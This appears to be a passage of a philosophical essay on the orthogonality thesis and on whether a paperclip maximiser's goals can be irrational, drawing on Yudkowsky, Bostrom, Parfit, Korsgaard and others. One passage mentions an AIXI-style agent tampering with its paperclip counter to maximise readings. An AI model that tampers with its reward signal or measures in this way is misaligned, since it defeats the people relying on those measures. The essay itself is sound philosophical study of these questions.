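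Another commenter's analysis shows that Pearce must assume both that nobody can know all the facts about an experience without having it and that nobody can feel pain without wanting it to stop. Yudkowsky disputed the first assumption, arguing that a prediction need not reproduce what it predicts. For example, a Goodstein sequence is a series of whole numbers that may grow enormously but always ends at zero, so a program that just prints zero gives the same final answer as one that works through every step. A maximiser might take similar short cuts when predicting the villagers. Kawoomba, another commenter, thought that a model of a suffering villager would itself suffer, so part of the maximiser would feel pain. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, but someone else pointed out that the maximiser would carry on as before unless the suffering part influenced its plans.

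As for whether feeling and motivation can come apart, Pearce himself suggested that heroin produces bliss without desire. If it does, an agent could know bliss from the inside and have no wish to produce any, and he would need to explain why pain is different. (Yudkowsky was sceptical of the example, because people who remember the bliss want more heroin.)

Even if understanding always brought some motivation with it, the motivation might be too weak. Suppose that grasping the villagers' thirst led the maximiser to subtract 50 for a poisoned well. The factory would still score 750 to the workshop's 700, so the maximiser would build the factory. Pearce's argument requires the agent to weigh experiences by their strength, whoever has them. He accepted that if a shortage of paperclips caused a superintelligence greater anguish than any human could feel, it would be entitled to put its own anguish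 first. His objection is therefore that nothing the maximiser feels about paperclips could outweigh what the villagers feel, not that it wants paperclips as such.

If the maximiser really cannot know what thirst is like, it seems to have the same excuse as Lois, who did not know about the salmonella in her fish. It knows that it is poisoning the well, but it cannot know the fact that would make this matter. Pearce could reply that the maximiser still falls short of the ideal agent, who knows everything. But so do all of us, and ignorance alone does not make our choices irrational.

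Pearce granted that one can imagine "narrow" superintelligences turning both humans and cows into paperclips without insight into what they were doing. To that extent, he and Yudkowsky agreed that a capable paperclip maximiser could exist, but they disagreed about whether to call it rational.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Some people doubt that a paperclip maximiser could exist, because they expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that paperclips are a silly thing to live for. Bostrom calls his opposing claim the orthogonality thesis, and pictures intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end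 reasoning.

He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complex goal, and an agent that strongly wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also does not imply that giving an agent whatever goal we chose would be easy in practice.

Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*, setting aside goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He appeals to AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would pursue any utility function at least about as well as any other agent could. No computer could run AIXI itself, and the computable versions need absurd amounts of computing power. But suppose that such an agent wanted paperclips and tried to design a smaller agent that could exist in our world and share its goal. Anyone who thinks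 that an efficient paperclip maximiser is impossible must say that this attempt would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong desire to succeed. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary and thinks that those who make them should argue for them.

In his later and longer *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky points out a limitation that affects this argument. A standard computable version of AIXI can pursue only goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. If we gave it a paperclip counter, it would try to maximise the counter's readings, and might do so by tampering with it. Yudkowsky's version of the thesis requires only that some possible design can pursue paperclips themselves. He cites theoretical designs that allow any utility function, though they too need unrealistic computing power.

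Yudkowsky also has a simpler argument. Suppose that aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still meet our other needs, such as eating. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem, so it should be able to solve it just as well. This would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required an agent to be blind to how pointless they are, and if that blindness also made it a worse planner. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect this. Anyone who doubts his argument then has to say which step in running a factory requires an agent to see that paperclips are pointless.

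Some other arguments for the thesis are weaker. One is that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, so there are a huge number of chances for one to be an intelligent paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky admits that this argument would work equally well for almost any property of a mind. It also fails if intelligence can't be combined with that goal, just as no number of integers would include one that is both even and odd. Armstrong observes that human beings already pursue a very wide range of goals, and would pursue almost anything with a gun to their heads. He suggests building the gunman and the victim into a single system, which would then pursue whatever the gunman demanded.

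Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. If they did, the people who build an agent could not make it keep the goal they gave it, even if they foresaw the change and did everything they could to prevent it. He adds that it sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all highly efficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He thinks this contrast shows how much the idea of convergence depends on its wording. But it also suggests that when we call a being rational, we often mean more than that it is efficient.

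### Intelligence and rationality

Bostrom avoids this difficulty by making a claim about intelligence rather than rationality. He explains that some philosophers use "rationality" in a "normatively thicker" sense than he intends by "intelligence". Derek Parfit, for example, thought it irrational to be indifferent to one's own suffering on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on that, because a person with this preference could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

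Bostrom says the same about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, an agent might lack the ability to understand them and still reason flawlessly about means. The factory-builder could therefore be irrational in the thicker sense even if Bostrom's thesis is true, and anyone who cites the thesis to prove otherwise claims more than he does. He focuses on intelligence because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system that fails some standard of reason may still be very dangerous.

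Bostrom also tries to keep the thesis independent of Hume. It would gain support from Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, because an agent could then learn any number of facts without acquiring a new goal from them. But many philosophers reject that view, and Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could survive without it:

- An agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override anything its beliefs motivate it to do. The maximiser that subtracts only 50 for a poisoned well is like this.
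- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be a superb engineer and never come to believe that the villagers' need is a reason to spare the well.
- An engineer might build a system so unlike us that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about how beliefs motivate people would then not apply to it, but it could still be very good at producing paperclips.

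Whether the agent is rational depends on which of these possibilities holds. An agent with an overriding desire for paperclips may be acting against its own judgement that it ought to spare the well, which many philosophers would call a clear case of irrationality. An agent that never forms this judgement has no such conflict, though it may have missed a reason to spare the well. If a system has no beliefs or desires at all, we can hardly call it irrational, but we cannot praise it for choosing good means to its ends either. Bostrom's more neutral term, "optimization process", seems about right for such a system.

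### Questions of fact and questions of value

Yudkowsky thinks the following argument rests on a misunderstanding of what a paperclip maximiser is doing. If caring about people is more justified than making paperclips, it seems that a superintelligence ought to notice. If it didn't, we might suspect that neither goal is more justified.

Yudkowsky starts from another passage of Hume's, about writers who begin by stating what is the case and then, without explanation, start telling us what ought to be. Hume concludes that we cannot derive the second kind of statement from the first. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that we can answer many factual questions without deciding anything about what is better or worse. For example, we can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it would be good to go outside.

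Yudkowsky prefers to think of the maximiser as an agent made entirely out of factual questions. It computes how many paperclips would result from a given action, and which action would result in the most. It does not rank the villagers' lives below paperclips in value, because it does not rank anything by value. He thinks it is useful up to a point to picture the maximiser as having values of its own, so that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips where we rank them by how good they are. But this picture tempts us to imagine an argument in which the maximiser defends its ranking and we defend ours. In the 2013 exchange he had said that he correctly judges that it is better to be moral than to be "paperclippy", while the maximiser correctly judges that it is more paperclippy to maximise paperclips, so their judgements do not contradict each other.

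When the maximiser builds the factory, we learn something about factories, and if it rewrote its own program, we would learn which programs lead to more paperclips. Neither choice is evidence that making paperclips is as justified as caring about people, because the agent never examined that question. For the same reason, its great intelligence is no evidence that its choice is justified or rational in the thicker sense. Yudkowsky says that the thesis does not imply moral relativism.

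He is impatient with philosophers who define intelligence or rationality so that it includes having reasonable ends. An agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture most of a star's energy, is no less powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent. That is true, and it matters a great deal to anyone the agent could affect. But it is no objection to the definition, since people who call a choice irrational don't expect the word to make the person who chose it less capable.

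Yudkowsky does have to reject "universalist moral internalism", his name for the view that knowledge of what is right must motivate any being that has it. A defender of this view could say that the maximiser does not truly understand what is right, even if it can predict everything people will ever say on the subject. This is close to Pearce's position on agony. Another option Yudkowsky lists is to give up internalism and accept that different agents need not come to pursue the same goal, whatever they learn.

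Giving up that view leaves open whether the villagers' need is a *reason* for the maximiser. On Williams's view it is not, because the maximiser could not reason from its existing motivations to sparing the well for the villagers' sake. His opponents think an agent can have reasons it is incapable of responding to, and they regard this inability as a defect in the maximiser.

### Possible agents and rational choices

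A programmer could easily build an agent that gave rain a probability of 0.6 whatever it observed. Evidence couldn't "grab control" of this agent, but we would still say that its beliefs were irrational. So we cannot infer that an agent is free of irrationality because someone could build it, or because nothing we could show it would make any difference.

A Humean will reply that beliefs, unlike desires, are supposed to match the world. A second reply is that an agent with fixed beliefs about the rain will tend to get wet, and so do badly by its own standards, whereas the paperclip maximiser does very well by its own. Both replies are serious, but they come from the older argument that rationality applies only to means, not from the account of how the maximiser works.

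Yudkowsky told Pearce that he would call an agent that only computes an action rational, as long as it modelled the world well and steered towards its target. The maximiser is unlike something arational, such as a flood that poisons a well, because its probabilities can fit the evidence or fail to, and it can make mistakes by its own standard.

The fact that it computes doesn't set it apart from us either. A neuroscientist might one day describe how the doctor's brain takes in facts about her patients and produces the movements that save them, without using the word "ought". We would still think her choices were open to criticism. The more important difference is that the doctor can stop and ask whether her patients' recovery is worth pursuing, while the maximiser as Yudkowsky describes it never asks this about paperclips. To show that its choice is irrational, a critic would have to say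 what it would discover if it did ask, and why wanting only paperclips is the wrong answer.

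## The view that some ends are irrational in themselves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defends the view that a person can know all the relevant facts, choose excellent means, and still be irrational because of what they want. This view is part of what he calls the Critical Present-aim Theory. The theory agrees with instrumentalists that what we have most reason to do generally depends on what we now want, but adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and give us no good reason to act. It also allows that a person may be irrational for lacking certain desires.

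Parfit uses "irrational" more broadly than most people do. He compares the word with "wicked", which we reserve for the worst acts, though many lesser acts deserve some moral criticism. For brevity, he calls a desire irrational if it is open to rational criticism at all. Irrationality in this sense comes in degrees, and a desire that is only somewhat open to criticism may still give a weak reason.

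On a milder theory, any desire can give a reason if the agent would keep it after learning the facts and thinking clearly. Parfit imagines that he prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, as in Hume's example, and that he owns a Doomsday Machine. If his preference survived clear thinking, the milder theory would make it rational for him to use the machine. Its defenders might answer that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a preference. If they mean this as a definition of clear thinking, they must already have decided which desires are irrational, and so have conceded that some desires are irrational in themselves. If they mean it as a prediction, it may be false, and it doesn't explain what is wrong with the preference. The prediction also wouldn't help with the paperclip maximiser, which by stipulation knows the facts, reasons well and still wants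 only paperclips.

### A man indifferent to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is a hedonist who cares greatly and equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he will choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

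Suppose that the Tuesday operation would cause 100 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 10. Most of us would give them utilities of minus 100 and minus 10. When the man books on Sunday, he gives them 0 and minus 10. The Tuesday operation has the higher expected utility by his own measure, so he makes no error about means in choosing it.

He hasn't made a mistake of fact either. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. He doesn't think that Tuesdays are holy or that pain on a Tuesday will do him good. He is odd only in what he cares about, so Hume's exceptions for false beliefs and badly chosen means do not cover him.

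Parfit asks why the man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday. The only answer is that the agony will be on a Tuesday, which is no reason, and Parfit thinks it irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. Other people who choose the worse pain may have a reason, such as wanting to do penance, toughen themselves or gain wisdom. Parfit also thinks that likes and dislikes cannot be irrational, even odd ones such as loving cold showers, or hating the squeak of chalk but not minding very similar squeaks. The charge of irrationality is most plausible when people choose between pains or pleasures.

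Parfit uses cruder versions of common attitudes to answer the objection that we can't usefully judge a man so unlike anyone we have met. One imaginary man cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he prefers three weeks of pain in 13 months' time to two weeks of pain in 11 months' time. Many of us also care less about pain that is further off, but our concern does not suddenly halve after 12 months. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, and nothing to those who live a mile and a quarter away. In Parfit's view, both men draw an arbitrary line, because the pains on either side of it are equally bad and differ only in when or where someone feels them.

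In a blog post, *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), the philosopher Richard Chappell adds that the Tuesday man fails to treat like cases alike, and that a more coherent set of desires would give future Tuesdays the same weight as other days. If so, we could fault the man for incoherence, which many instrumentalists also count as irrational. But he does treat all future Tuesday pains alike, and all other future pains alike. We can call Tuesday and Wednesday pains alike only if we judge that the day makes no difference to how much a pain matters, and the man's preferences show no such judgement. This charge of incoherence therefore depends on a view about what is worth caring about.

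### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit uses a simpler case to attack what he calls subjectivism, the view that all our reasons for acting come from our present desires, or from those we would now have if we deliberated well with full information. He imagines someone who has no desire to avoid a period of future agony, even after such deliberation, and no other desire that the agony would frustrate. As T. R. Edward sets it out, the argument has two premises, and the conclusion follows directly:

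1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

The argument is valid, and few people would reject the first premise. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, contrasts the argument with an older objection, that subjectivism gives people no reason to be moral unless being moral serves some concern they already have. Many subjectivists accept that result, but it is much harder to accept that a person facing agony may have no reason to avoid it.

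Sobel accepts the first premise and attacks the second, starting from Parfit's own account of agony. Parfit thinks that a painful state is bad because we dislike the sensation, and that we don't dislike it for a reason. How the sensation feels does not by itself give us reasons. He distinguishes this dislike from the desire not to be in pain. We can dislike only a sensation that we are having now, but we can also want to avoid pain next week. And the desire not to be in pain is fulfilled if the sensation stops or if we stop minding it, whereas a dislike isn't the kind of thing that can be fulfilled. So the indifferent person will dislike his agony when it comes, but has no desire now that would give him a reason to prevent it.

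Sobel answers that this shows only that disliking a sensation differs from one kind of desire. It could still be a desire of another kind, one that subjectivists would have good grounds to trust. They often say that a desire gives a reason only if the agent knows what its object is really like, and nobody knows better what a pain is like than the person having it. The remaining problem is that the dislike is still in the future. Sobel thinks Parfit defines subjectivism too narrowly by counting only present attitudes. If future dislikes can also give us reasons now, a subjectivist can say that the Tuesday man ought to take Tuesday's pain into account on Sunday.

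A follower of Bernard Williams might find this reply too generous, because it gives the man a reason unconnected to anything he now cares about. Sobel's subjectivist can still say that the reason comes from the man's own attitudes, not from a value independent of what anyone feels. Subjectivists may be able to answer the agony argument this way, but they then have to accept that an agent can have reasons that aren't based on his present desires.

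### The saucer of mud and the radios

The arguments so far concern pain, which almost everyone agrees is worth avoiding. Another argument concerns things that nobody seems to have any reason to want. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe invites anyone who thinks a person could want anything at all to tell someone "I want a saucer of mud." The listener will probably ask what it is for. If the speaker says it isn't for anything, the listener will look for some respect in which the mud seems desirable. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or delightful in some way, or the speaker just wants a thing to call his own. Anscombe calls an answer of this sort a desirability characterisation. If the speaker rejects every suggestion and repeats that he just wants the mud, we no longer understand what he is telling us.

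Anscombe requires only that the speaker see what he wants as good in *some* way. He may be wrong that the mud is good, and many kinds of answer would do, including that he enjoys it. Parfit makes a similar point about reasons. When someone reads a book, her reason is usually that it is witty or explains something, not that she wants to read it. Parfit therefore suggests that it is irrational to desire something in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something worth avoiding.

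Warren Quinn (1993), in *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, describes a man who turns on every radio that he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. He is just disposed to turn radios on. Quinn denies that this gives the man even a weak reason to turn one on. The disposition explains what he does but doesn't make it sensible. Quinn is attacking the view that a desire is just a state that combines with our beliefs to produce action. If such a state gives the man no reason to act, a desire must involve something more before it can give anyone a reason.

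The paperclip maximiser, as Yudkowsky describes it, seems much like Quinn's man, since it neither enjoys clips nor believes that they are valuable. It plans far better than he does, as he only goes from radio to radio. But he could learn to plan too, and might then buy up old radios, stockpile batteries and build a power station to run them all. If he had no reason to turn on radios before, getting better at it doesn't seem to give him one.

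Humeans can answer Quinn by saying that a real desire involves feeling. Someone who wants the radios on will enjoy the thought of them being on and feel uneasy when they are off. Once we add these feelings to the example, it is less obvious that he has no reason to turn them on. This is a plausible account of human desire. But if the man, as Quinn describes him, has no reason to turn on radios because he lacks the right feelings, then a maximiser that feels nothing has no reason to pursue its goals either.

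Other Humeans may insist that Quinn's man has a reason, though such a weak one that we hardly notice it. Hubin said something similar about the thirsty hiker whom the Devil offers an ale. An ordinary person has other concerns that outweigh turning on radios, whereas the maximiser has none to outweigh its interest in clips. Quinn's supporters will reply that we can remove the competing concerns. Suppose the man has a free afternoon, the electricity costs nothing and nobody will hear the noise. Many of us still can't see any reason for him to turn on the radios.

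Quinn's man can regard his disposition as a compulsion that interferes with the life he wants, whereas the maximiser has no other values by which to criticise its interest in clips. This difference might matter, but an agent doesn't endorse a goal merely by being unable to question it. If the maximiser's goal gives it a reason just because the goal guides everything it does, it is hard to deny that Quinn's man has a reason too.

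Even if wanting paperclips is only a disposition, we can still tell good means from bad ones. The factory makes more clips than the workshop, just as a new battery is better than an empty one for getting an old radio working. We can therefore explain why the maximiser built the factory, and praise its planning, without supposing that anything counted in favour of building it. Parfit likewise distinguishes the reason that explains an act from a good reason for doing it.

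### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's own values, so an agent with coherent but strange enough values would have strange reasons. She thinks we call the Tuesday man irrational partly because we have not imagined him in enough detail.

According to Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street considers two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he doesn't care about the next day's operation, but on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to cancel it, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. Parfit's wording suggests something like this, since he says that the man cares about pain in the normal way throughout each Tuesday. But then we may be objecting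 to the conflict, or to the suffering that the Monday self imposes on the Tuesday self, and not to the indifference.

In the other version, the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy, and supposes that some strange evolutionary history has given him a regular cycle of moods. On Tuesdays he can feel a burning sensation with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Since it doesn't distress him, it seems sensible of him to have his operations on Tuesdays. His attitudes fit together so well that it is much harder to call him irrational.

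Chappell objects that Indy is no longer choosing greater suffering. Indy schedules his painful operations for the day when they won't make him suffer, as any of us might. His detachment doesn't depend on knowing what day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preferences may depend on this change in how pain feels, not on the day itself.

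Chappell thinks that Street has left out a third version, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his indifference depends on his thinking of the day *as Tuesday*. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, pain will be as agonising for him as it is for us. To test for this kind of indifference, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

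- On Tuesday, the machine will make the man suffer intensely. If necessary, it will first convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

If Indy is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, and Chappell thinks that he then no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, so he is not an example of the indifference Parfit described.

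This is a fair test because it changes only the day and keeps the experience the same. Street could still reply that the third man need not regret his choice. If he is told afterwards that it was Tuesday all along, he may say that in that case it didn't matter. His choice conflicts with none of his own beliefs or values. Many people will still find him irrational, and they must think there is something wrong with not caring about his own agony, however well that indifference fits with his other attitudes. Chappell has shown that Street's picture of Indy does not remove this intuition, but he has not given her an independent reason to trust it.

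Allan Gibbard's example of an "ideally coherent Caligula" illustrates Street's point with cruelty instead of imprudence. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows the facts and his values are consistent, so consistency alone gives him no reason to stop. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, but she doubts that any actual human being could be like him, since real tyrants have many other desires and make many mistakes. She also thinks that if we imagined him in full detail, he would seem more like an alien than a wicked man. She adds that the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

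Street also uses these characters to ask how her opponents know that their own values are right. She adds a man who cares most about counting blades of grass and another who cares most about clasping his hands. If some things are worth wanting whatever anyone thinks, these characters have all missed the truth. Many coherent sets of values are possible, so she argues that we have probably missed it too, and that believing otherwise would be like believing we hold the winning ticket in a lottery. Chappell answers in *Moral lottery* (2011) that we give every ticket the same chance because we know how lotteries work, but have no such grounds for thinking that values centred on hand-clasping are as likely to be true as values that condemn torture. He is right that we needn't treat them as equally likely. But if we favour the second only because we already find torture horrible, Street will say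 that we are relying on the judgements she asked us to defend.

### What still applies to an agent that feels nothing

The complaint about arbitrary lines mostly doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser. Pain on a Tuesday differs from pain on a Wednesday only in its date, but a paperclip is a different kind of thing from a staple or a healthy villager. A maximiser that ignored clips made on Tuesdays would share the Tuesday man's fault, but an ordinary one doesn't. It must still decide when a bent piece of wire counts as a clip, and the exact boundary may be arbitrary, but people who care about forests have the same difficulty deciding when a small group of trees counts as one.

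The maximiser cares about nobody at any distance, so the criticism of the man who helps only people living within a mile of him doesn't apply to it either. Parfit says that a complete lack of concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". He also describes a version of his theory on which reason requires everyone to care about other people's needs. On that version the factory-builder would be irrational to ignore the villagers, but in 1984 Parfit deliberately left open whether to accept it. Caligula is easier to criticise because he wants something worth avoiding, whereas the maximiser bears the villagers no ill will.

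The agony argument starts from an agent's reason to avoid *its own* agony. If the maximiser can't feel anything, it has no future agony to avoid. The villagers can suffer, but to show that their suffering gives the maximiser a reason, we would need the further premise that everyone has a reason to prevent anyone's agony. That premise is much closer to the claim that everyone has a reason to be moral, which subjectivists are more willing to deny. Still, if the agony argument succeeds, the maximiser's defenders can no longer appeal to the general principle that reasons come only from present desires. They would have to explain why the maximiser's goal is beyond criticism when a human's indifference to agony is not.

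The case is different for a maximiser that could feel pain. Suppose it could run either of two workshops, each of which would make 700 clips, but one would put it in agony. It would have no preference between them, because it scores them only by clips. If the painful workshop made 701 clips, it would choose that one. This agent ignores its own agony on every day of the week, so it doesn't draw an arbitrary line between days, but by the first premise of the agony argument it is ignoring a reason. Sobel's subjectivist could agree that the agent has this reason, because the agent will dislike the pain when it comes.

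The demand for a desirability characterisation applies most directly to the unfeeling maximiser. It can't answer that paperclips are useful, because it wants them even where there is no paper to hold together. A person who filled her house with paperclips might find them beautiful, or just like the idea. Parfit allows for such desires. He calls Thomas Nagel's example, wanting there to be parsley on the moon, "an excellent whim". But an agent that feels nothing can't find paperclips beautiful or like the idea of them, so the lack of feeling that protects it from the agony argument also leaves it without the best defence of an eccentric taste.

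The maximiser also lacks an indirect reason to pursue its goal. Parfit thinks that a claustrophobic person may have an irrational desire to leave a room she knows to be safe, and yet have a good reason to leave, because she intensely dislikes being there. A person who was miserable whenever she stopped making paperclips would have a similar reason to carry on. The maximiser would not be miserable, so it has a reason to carry on only if the goal itself provides one.

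A defender could say that a well-made object has a little value for its own sake. On Parfit's theory, the maximiser would then have a weak reason to want such an object. We could still object that a poisoned well matters far more than 100 clips. But this objection brings back the question of whether reason requires the maximiser to care about the villagers at all.

Suppose instead that paperclips are in no respect worth wanting for their own sake. The maximiser then has no good reason to build the factory, but that alone does not show that it is irrational. What an agent has reason to do can differ from what it is rational to do if the agent is ignorant of relevant facts, as in the case of Lois and her fish. But Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that the two are the same when the agent knows the relevant facts. The maximiser knows all the relevant facts about the clips and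 the well, so its choice is irrational by this standard.

Anscombe's argument may lead to a different verdict. She says that the primitive sign of wanting something is trying to get it, but she ascribes wanting only to creatures with sensation. If the maximiser has no sensation, she would probably deny that it wants paperclips in the sense that interests her. We could still say that it "wants" paperclips to predict what it will do, but we would have no reason to call its goal irrational.

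## The view that reason itself commits an agent to certain ends

Parfit and Anscombe criticise a goal by asking whether there is anything good about its object. Kantians try to criticise goals without first deciding what is valuable. They argue that anyone who acts for a purpose, or even just accepts that she should take the means to her ends, is already committed to certain ends. If they are right, instrumentalists who praise the factory-builder for choosing its means well have accepted a premise that counts against its goal.

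Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives from a categorical one. A hypothetical imperative applies to an agent only if the agent has a certain end, as when a doctor tells a patient to take her pills if she wants to recover. The categorical imperative binds every rational being, whatever it wants. Instrumentalists accept only hypothetical imperatives, and Korsgaard considers this position incoherent.

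### A norm that an agent cannot break

Korsgaard starts from the idea that a norm can guide an agent only if the agent could fail to follow it. We can sensibly tell someone to keep her promises because she might break them, but there is no point in telling her to obey the law of gravity.

Korsgaard thinks that Hume's account of ends leaves no room for failure. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, quotes her example of Howard, a man in his thirties who must have a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty. Howard refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has made no mistake of fact, and he agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needles. Most of us would call him irrational. But if Howard's end is whatever he wants most, and his behaviour shows what he wants most, then his end is to avoid injections, and refusing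 them is an effective means to it.

We can set out the argument in steps:

1. A norm can guide an agent only if the agent could break it.
2. On Hume's view, an agent's end is what it wants most, and what it wants most is whatever it actually pursues.
3. So an agent never fails to pursue its end, and cannot break the norm of taking the means.
4. To make failure possible, we must distinguish an agent's end from what it actually pursues.
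5. We can do this only if having an end involves a commitment, so that the agent ought to pursue the end even when it doesn't.
6. So there is no norm of taking the means unless there are also norms for having ends.

The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case because, by definition, it never fails to maximise and so cannot break the norm. We earlier imagined a maximiser that built the workshop by mistake, but strictly speaking, an agent that did this would have stopped being a maximiser. We could call its choice a mistake only because we assumed that its utility function didn't depend on what it did. An observer who inferred its goal from its behaviour alone would conclude that it preferred the workshop.

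An agent that never fails to follow reason may still be rational. Kant described a perfect will that could never depart from the principles of reason. He held that "ought" does not apply to such a will, since it already wills what reason requires, but he thought it no less rational for that. A defender of the maximiser could likewise say that it is rational even though it needs no guidance, because it always chooses the best means.

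Korsgaard complains that Hume's account makes all of us, when we choose means, like a man who counts whatever he writes down as the right answer to a sum. He never gets a sum wrong, but he isn't good at arithmetic, whereas a perfect mathematician gets every sum right because she understands arithmetic.

Sinhababu answers on Hume's behalf that we can distinguish an agent's ends from its actions without any norm for having ends. Someone acts according to how strongly her desires move her at that moment, and seeing or vividly imagining something can strengthen her desire for it. But what it is rational for her to do depends on her standing desires. When a man who is trying to quit smoking is asleep, his friends can truly say that he wants to quit more than he wants to smoke. This standing preference explains why he avoids smoky rooms, where he knows he would give in. Howard can probably picture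 the needle much more clearly than his life as a happy sixty-year-old, so he acts on his fear even though his standing desire to live is stronger.

A machine could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its standing utility function gives each clip a value of 1, but a fault in its planner doubles the score of any project whose site it can see. It can see only the workshop's site. The workshop would make 700 expected clips and the factory 800, but the fault raises the workshop's score to 1,400. The machine therefore builds the workshop and gives up 100 expected clips by its own standing measure. We can say that it has broken the norm of taking the means to its ends without saying which goals it should have.

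Korsgaard could ask why the standing desire should have more authority than the momentary one, since both are just facts about what moves the agent. Sinhababu replies that when we judge whether someone is rational, our intuitions are about her standing desires. Perhaps this brings in a norm about ends, but that norm doesn't favour any particular goal, so it doesn't count against the machine, whose standing desire is for paperclips.

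Step 6 has the same limitation. Even if every agent must treat its end as one that it ought to pursue, the end need not be human welfare. Korsgaard considers a heroic existentialist who simply takes his own will at a certain moment to be binding and sticks to the end he chose. An agent might commit itself to making paperclips in that way. She therefore needs a further argument to show which ends reason requires. In other work, she argues that we treat our ends as worth pursuing because we have chosen them, so we must value the power of choice in ourselves, and then in other people.

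*Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason* (Wallace 2001) examines whether choosing an end involves endorsing it, as Korsgaard supposes. Wallace agrees with her that rational agents have a capacity for choice that is more than the interplay of beliefs and desires. But he also points out that people can be clever in pursuing ends they don't endorse. A man may believe that he ought not to take revenge on a colleague, decide to do it anyway, and plan it brilliantly. If he overlooked an obvious step, we would criticise his planning just as we would if he approved of his goal. So the norm of taking the means to one's ends seems able to apply to someone who doesn't endorse his end, and perhaps also to a maximiser that never considers whether paperclips are worth making.

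### A rule that no agent can do without

James Dreier, a philosopher sympathetic to Hume, argues that the norm of taking the means to one's ends has a special status that moral norms lack. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes Dreier's version, the means/ends rule: if you desire something and believe that an action will bring it about, you ought to do that action.

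Dreier bases his argument on a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts that A is true, and that if A is true then B is true, but refuses to conclude that B is true. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if both of those claims are true then B must be true. The tortoise writes it down and still refuses to accept B. More premises won't help, because he already has all he needs but is unwilling to draw conclusions from them.

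Dreier's counterpart to the tortoise is Ann, who has a desire and knows how to satisfy it, but isn't moved to act. Suppose we give her a second desire, to follow the means/ends rule. She could satisfy this desire by taking the means to her original end, but she will only be moved to do so if she already follows the rule. Adding further desires would raise the same problem. Jollimore notes that Ann can follow the rule without ever having thought about it, as long as she is motivated to act as it requires.

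On this view, the factory-builder can ask why it should care about the villagers and keep making plans whatever we answer. If it asked why it should take the means to its ends, and waited for an answer before doing anything, it would never build anything. That is a good reason to treat the means/ends rule differently from a moral rule. Ann's case also shows that an agent can break a rule it cannot coherently reject, so Dreier's rule passes Korsgaard's test.

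Still, a rule may be indispensable without being the only rule. Jollimore discusses the parallel argument about belief, which is essentially Carroll's. Nobody can reason without drawing logical inferences, but logic can only work on beliefs we already have, so we need some other method for forming beliefs in the first place. Similarly, the means/ends rule works only on ends an agent already has. A Humean will say that we need no method for acquiring ends, because ends are simply facts about what an agent wants. Dreier's argument gives no grounds for preferring this answer to the Kantian one, since both sides can agree that Ann needs the rule.

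Jollimore also doubts that everyone who rejects a good reason is irrational. He thinks it would be a stretch to call someone irrational for doubting that science provides compelling evidence, though we might fairly call that person unreasonable. He suggests we could say the same of someone who rejects moral reasons. If so, the factory-builder may be unreasonable to ignore the villagers without being irrational.

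### Parity between means and morals

The philosopher Jean Hampton defended moral norms by appealing to the norm of taking the means to our ends, in an argument that Finlay explains and then attacks. The norm is supposed to apply to us whatever we want, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. It can't come from a general desire to take the means to our ends either, even if evolution has given us all one, because the norm is supposed to apply whether or not we have that desire. Instrumentalists must therefore accept at least one command that comes from reason and not from desire.

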